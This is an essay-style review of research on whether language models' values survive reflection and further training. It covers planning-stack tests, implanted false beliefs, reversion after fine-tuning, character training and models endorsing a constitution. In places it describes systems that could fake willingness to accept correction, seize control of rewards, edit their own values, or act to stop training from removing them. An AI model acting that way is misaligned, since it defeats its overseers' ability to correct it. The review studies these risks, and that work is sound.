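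Reflective endorsement might filter values far more strongly in a system that could edit its own weights than it does in people. A smoker who wants to quit has to wait for her craving to fade, and it may return. A system that found a similar tendency in its weights could remove it permanently in one step. This may be difficult in practice, because a network could use the same weights for a value and for knowledge the system needs. But if the system could choose its successor's training data, it could leave out whatever had produced the value, without having to find the value in its weights.

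AI systems also have no bodies to renew their desires, as hunger renews a dieter's. Once training stops, values that a system doesn't want have no such support. While training continues, though, developers control the rewards. If they keep rewarding a system for accepting correction, the rewards might renew its willingness to do so, whatever the system thinks of it, just as hunger renews a dieter's taste for sugar. This might not work if the system learns to fake that willingness or gains control of the rewards.

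## Tests of value stability in language models

A language model's answers can change in three ways that are easy to confuse. A user may talk a model out of an opinion during a conversation, but the weights stay the same, so the opinion will probably return in the next conversation. Further training changes the weights, but people choose the training. In self-directed change, the model would decide which of its values to keep, and that decision would reshape its own weights or those of a successor. Omohundro and Turner wrote about self-directed change, but researchers have mostly measured the first two.

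### When a model steps back from its plan

Lucassen worried that unreflective alignment, meaning good behaviour that might not last if a system examined its values, would fail once systems learned to reconsider their plans. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) tested parts of this argument on OpenAI's models of the time. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest, but researchers could repeat the tests on newer ones.

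Suppose an AI is repairing a website to follow its user's instructions. To repair the website, it is checking the payment page, and to check the page, it is reading one file of code. Lucassen's team call this sequence a "planning stack". There is a "counterfactual priority change" at a given level if the AI would end up doing something different by planning again from there with everything it now knows. When that happens, the AI should step back. For example, if it learns that the payment company's servers are down, planning again from "repair the website" would no longer lead to reading the file, so it should stop reading. Before it learned about the servers, stepping back would only have led it to the same plan.

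A system that followed this rule exactly would apply it even to the top level, following its user's instructions. The researchers therefore identified two risk factors: that a system steps back according to the rule, and that it would change its high-level preferences if it examined them.

To test for stepping back, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and the more capable GPT-4 quadratic equations and told the models to try factoring first, switching to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They meant to use only equations that don't factor, though at least two of their published examples do. They then stopped each solution at intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer yes only at the moment it switched. GPT-4 answered yes more often just before it switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. But the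 answers varied a good deal with the wording of the question, and the researchers had to choose one wording arbitrarily.

In another experiment, four models chose repeatedly among three levers with different average payouts, a simple test of how well they change plans in response to new information. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but the three versions of GPT-4 showed no clear trend.

To test for unstable preferences, the researchers showed GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 every pair from a set of six cards in the game Dominion and asked which card they would rather have. Sometimes the answers formed a cycle, in which a model preferred a first card to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Someone could exploit a model with such preferences by charging a little for each trade around the cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle,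 GPT-4 always chose to remove it, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

Lucassen and colleagues conclude that both risk factors increased with scale and capability. Their results on stepping back support this, at least for the equations. The results on preferences are harder to interpret, because GPT-4 was more willing to give up inconsistent preferences but had fewer of them. The researchers accept that more capable models could have been moving either towards a stable set of preferences that allowed human correction or towards resisting correction. A preference between two cards is also hardly a value, and the experiment recorded GPT-4's choice to remove a cycle in its preferences but did not record whether it chose differently afterwards.

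### Scrutiny within a conversation

Later experiments on newer models tested whether a belief can survive the model's own scrutiny. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents written as if it were true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The false facts ranged from the plausible, such as that a golfer had turned down a new league, to the egregious, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

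The researchers then challenged the beliefs by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Most of the beliefs survived. The model often abandoned a fact when the researchers had only stated it in the instructions, without training the model on it.

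In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, implanted beliefs were about as strong after roughly 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) of critical reasoning as after none. When the model reached an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed that answer later.

Implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A new belief seems to survive scrutiny unless it conflicts with too much of what the model already knows. But these facts were also harder to implant, so the model may have believed them less strongly even before scrutiny. Scrutiny also suppressed these beliefs more than it eroded them, since the model would presumably go back to the false law in its next physics problem. Slocum's team studied only factual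 beliefs, and values might behave differently.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of its instructions. This worked better than ordinary instructions, but the model gave up these beliefs more easily under push-back than beliefs trained in one by one. Whether a belief survives an argument therefore seems to depend partly on how the model acquired it.

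Reasoning can also hide a tendency that training has left in a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a model that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on a fairly small set of examples, of which none, 75% or all were harmful. It also varies how much each version reasoned before answering. These are the percentages of aligned answers, roughly those a developer would want, on questions involving self-interest. The last two rows are the first row minus the reported gaps.

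| Harmful examples in fine-tuning | No reasoning | 256 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 93.9 | 96.7 |
| 75% | 63.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| All | 44.6 | 73.5 | 79.8 |

The version with 75% harmful examples scored 21 points below the version with none when they answered without reasoning, but only 5 points below after a few sentences of reasoning. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since reasoning pushed every version towards 100%. But the harmful tendency was still there, and a researcher who always let the model reason first would have missed most of it. The same comparison could help to separate suppression from erosion, because a value that training had removed shouldn't reappear when the model answers without reasoning.

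When a model reconsiders an answer, it may just produce a more typical one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how five models and a group of people revised their answers to test questions. On reflection, all five models moved closer to their typical output for the question, while the people moved slightly away from it. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five, moved the most. The questions were not about values, but if models reconsider values in the same way, a model that seems to reject an unusual value on reflection might only be returning to its default answer.

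### Values under further training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, gave an early explanation of why values that developers train into a model can be easy to remove. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then shape its behaviour, or "align" it, with much smaller datasets. Ji's team argue that any later disturbance mostly affects what the model learned from the smaller datasets. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where a pull on the chain stretches the weakest spring most. In their model, this product is the same for every dataset:

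|*D*| × Δ

Here |*D*| is the size of the dataset and Δ is how far the disturbance moves the model's behaviour away from that dataset. If the pre-training text is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the disturbance moves the model's behaviour 1,000 times further from the alignment data than from the pre-training text.

Ji's team report roughly this pattern in real models. Under further fine-tuning, the effects of alignment declined quickly until the models were close to their pre-training behaviour, and then the decline slowed. The tendency was stronger in larger models. Models with deeper alignment also reverted faster, so thorough training may not make a value more secure. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples trigger more of this reversion than others.

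On this account, a model could lose a value just because much less text supports it than supports the behaviour it replaced. Whether the model would endorse the value, judging by its other values, does not affect whether the value survives.

The content of later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on examples of general helpfulness and another on programming examples. On English questions about animals, the starting model scored 60%, the helpfulness copy 36% and the programming copy 65%.

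Reinforcement learning weakened the value more. On the full multilingual question set, the starting model's scores work out to about 44%. The score was 15% after training for helpfulness and 30% after training on programming, so programming did not fully protect the value here.

Turner suggested that a minor value could survive competition from other values but might not survive direct opposition. The helpfulness examples probably contained few arguments against caring about animals, yet the score fell 24 points after fine-tuning. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness and compassion use overlapping parts of the network, so training one disturbs the other. If that is right, a value may be most at risk from values that resemble it, whether or not they conflict with it.

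Some of the fall may have come from the helpfulness copy becoming less thorough in discussing morality in general, since it also did worse on English questions about other moral problems. But its answers about animals were worse in other languages too, although all the fine-tuning was in English, so it had not just picked up a new style of English. The experiment didn't include Llama before its compassion training, so it is hard to say how much of the added compassion was left.

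Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, prefer six specific cheeses, and favour America. One version of these rules gave no reasons. Another gave the reason that the model's constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other four rules from America's interests. After this training, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did.

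The researchers then trained the models further, often with rewards for breaking one of the rules. The cheese preference mostly survived. The preference for America often eroded, even when the new training didn't reward breaking any rules and even when the researchers kept rewarding the model for following its constitution. The experiment did not test why the two preferences fared differently. Favouring one country may have conflicted with the rest of the model's character in a way that liking cheese did not, but the preferences may also have differed in strength or in how closely they resembled the new training.

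The reasons for the rules made little difference. This counts against the idea that a value is safer when other values depend on it, because loyalty to America was no more durable in the version where it supported everything else. However, the model may have learned to repeat these reasons without its behaviour coming to depend on them. The researchers also taught each version only once and tested only one small model.

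When rewarded for breaking the rule against harm, the models kept the rule but made more and more exceptions to it. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued in their written reasoning that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same rewards. The rules also kept some influence in other situations. Even after Khursheed and colleagues had rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models cheated about half as often as the original model on a different kind of task.

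Other recent results are mixed. Khursheed's team reports that Kutasov and colleagues found in 2026 that the effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through later training for harmlessness. In the same year, Baines and colleagues found that a small share of conflicting examples could erase the effects of similar early training. Values seem to last longer when later training doesn't reward the opposite behaviour, but the America result shows that this is not always enough. Seawell and colleagues note that some models have also acted to stop training from removing their values.

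### Training a model on its own reflections

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, came closer to self-directed change by using a model's own reflections as training data. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and gave each model 11 different characters in separate copies, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. The method had three steps:

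1. The researchers described each character in about ten first-person statements.
2. Another model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained the copy to prefer those answers to its own.
3. The copy wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, such as biographies of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then trained it on the results.

To test what the reflections added in the last step, the researchers had the original model answer a question in its ordinary manner and the trained copy continue the conversation. A classifier then tried to identify the copy's character from what it wrote. Adding the reflections raised the classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. The reflections also made the characters more resistant to instructions to stop role-playing.

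We would expect this if Hume was right that a disposition grows stronger when it reflects on itself and approves. It also illustrates the problem with his idea, since the averages include the malicious character. But the copies that reflected also received more training. Maiya and colleagues did not compare them with copies that had the same amount of extra training on other in-character text, so we can't tell whether reflection itself made the difference. The models also reflected as the characters they had already learned to play, and nobody asked them to look for traits they would rather lose. The researchers chose the subjects for reflection and decided to train on the results, so the models did not direct the change.

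Researchers could use a similar method to test the filter claim more cleanly than they can in people, because they can start with identical copies of a model. They could give the model a preference for certain cheeses, then train half of its copies to disapprove of that preference and the other half to disapprove of something unrelated. Each copy would write about how it would like to change, and the researchers would train it on what it wrote. If disapproval acts as a filter, the first group should lose more of the preference, even when the copies have to choose a cheese without reasoning. The researchers would need to measure the preference just before the copies started writing, in case the disapproval training had already weakened it.

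### Asking a model whether it endorses its values

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character that the company wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses the document in training. Anthropic tries to explain its rules because it wants Claude to understand the reasoning behind them and ideally agree with it, which comes close to hoping for reflective endorsement. Anthropic hopes that Claude's values will survive reflection, but it wants Claude's support for human oversight to hold even if they don't, and even when Claude is confident in reasoning that supports undermining that oversight.

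Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) states that the later stages of training aimed to make the model's behaviour fit the constitution, and it includes a section on the model's views of that document. An independent summary titled *Claude's Constitution* reports that Anthropic showed four models the constitution's full text and asked each of them 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Mythos Preview said yes in its first sentence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, but only after discussing tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%.

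These reports are weak evidence of reflective endorsement, because the constitution had helped shape at least some of the models judging it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that in late 2025 a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values, and that Anthropic confirmed it had used the document in training. A model trained on a different constitution might approve of its own just as readily.

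In Khursheed's experiment, the researchers asked their models why they had chosen an American company. One version cited its constitution and another cited benefits to America, as each had learned to do. Yet these versions behaved much alike under further training. The earlier training had changed the reasons they gave but had little effect on how well their values lasted.

Models may also know little about their own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what language models say about themselves is generic. Training models to simulate themselves hardly improved how well their self-descriptions matched their behaviour. On one measure, the score went from 0.18 to 0.19 for a Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for a Qwen model. Research on choice blindness found that even people will defend opinions they never held, so a model's fluent reasons for a value don't prove that it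 holds that value.

Maiya and colleagues avoided self-reports by giving a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and telling it to adopt one without saying which. A second model then judged from the reply which trait the first had chosen. This method measures a model's tendencies better than self-reports do, but it can't show whether the model approves of them.

A model's criticisms may be more informative than its approval, since a model that had only learned to agree would be less likely to object. Anthropic also asked its models what they would change in the constitution and which provision was weakest. But training can also teach a model to offer mild criticism. A stricter test would be to show the model a constitution with several provisions reversed. If it endorsed that version as readily as the real one, we could learn very little from its approval of the real one.
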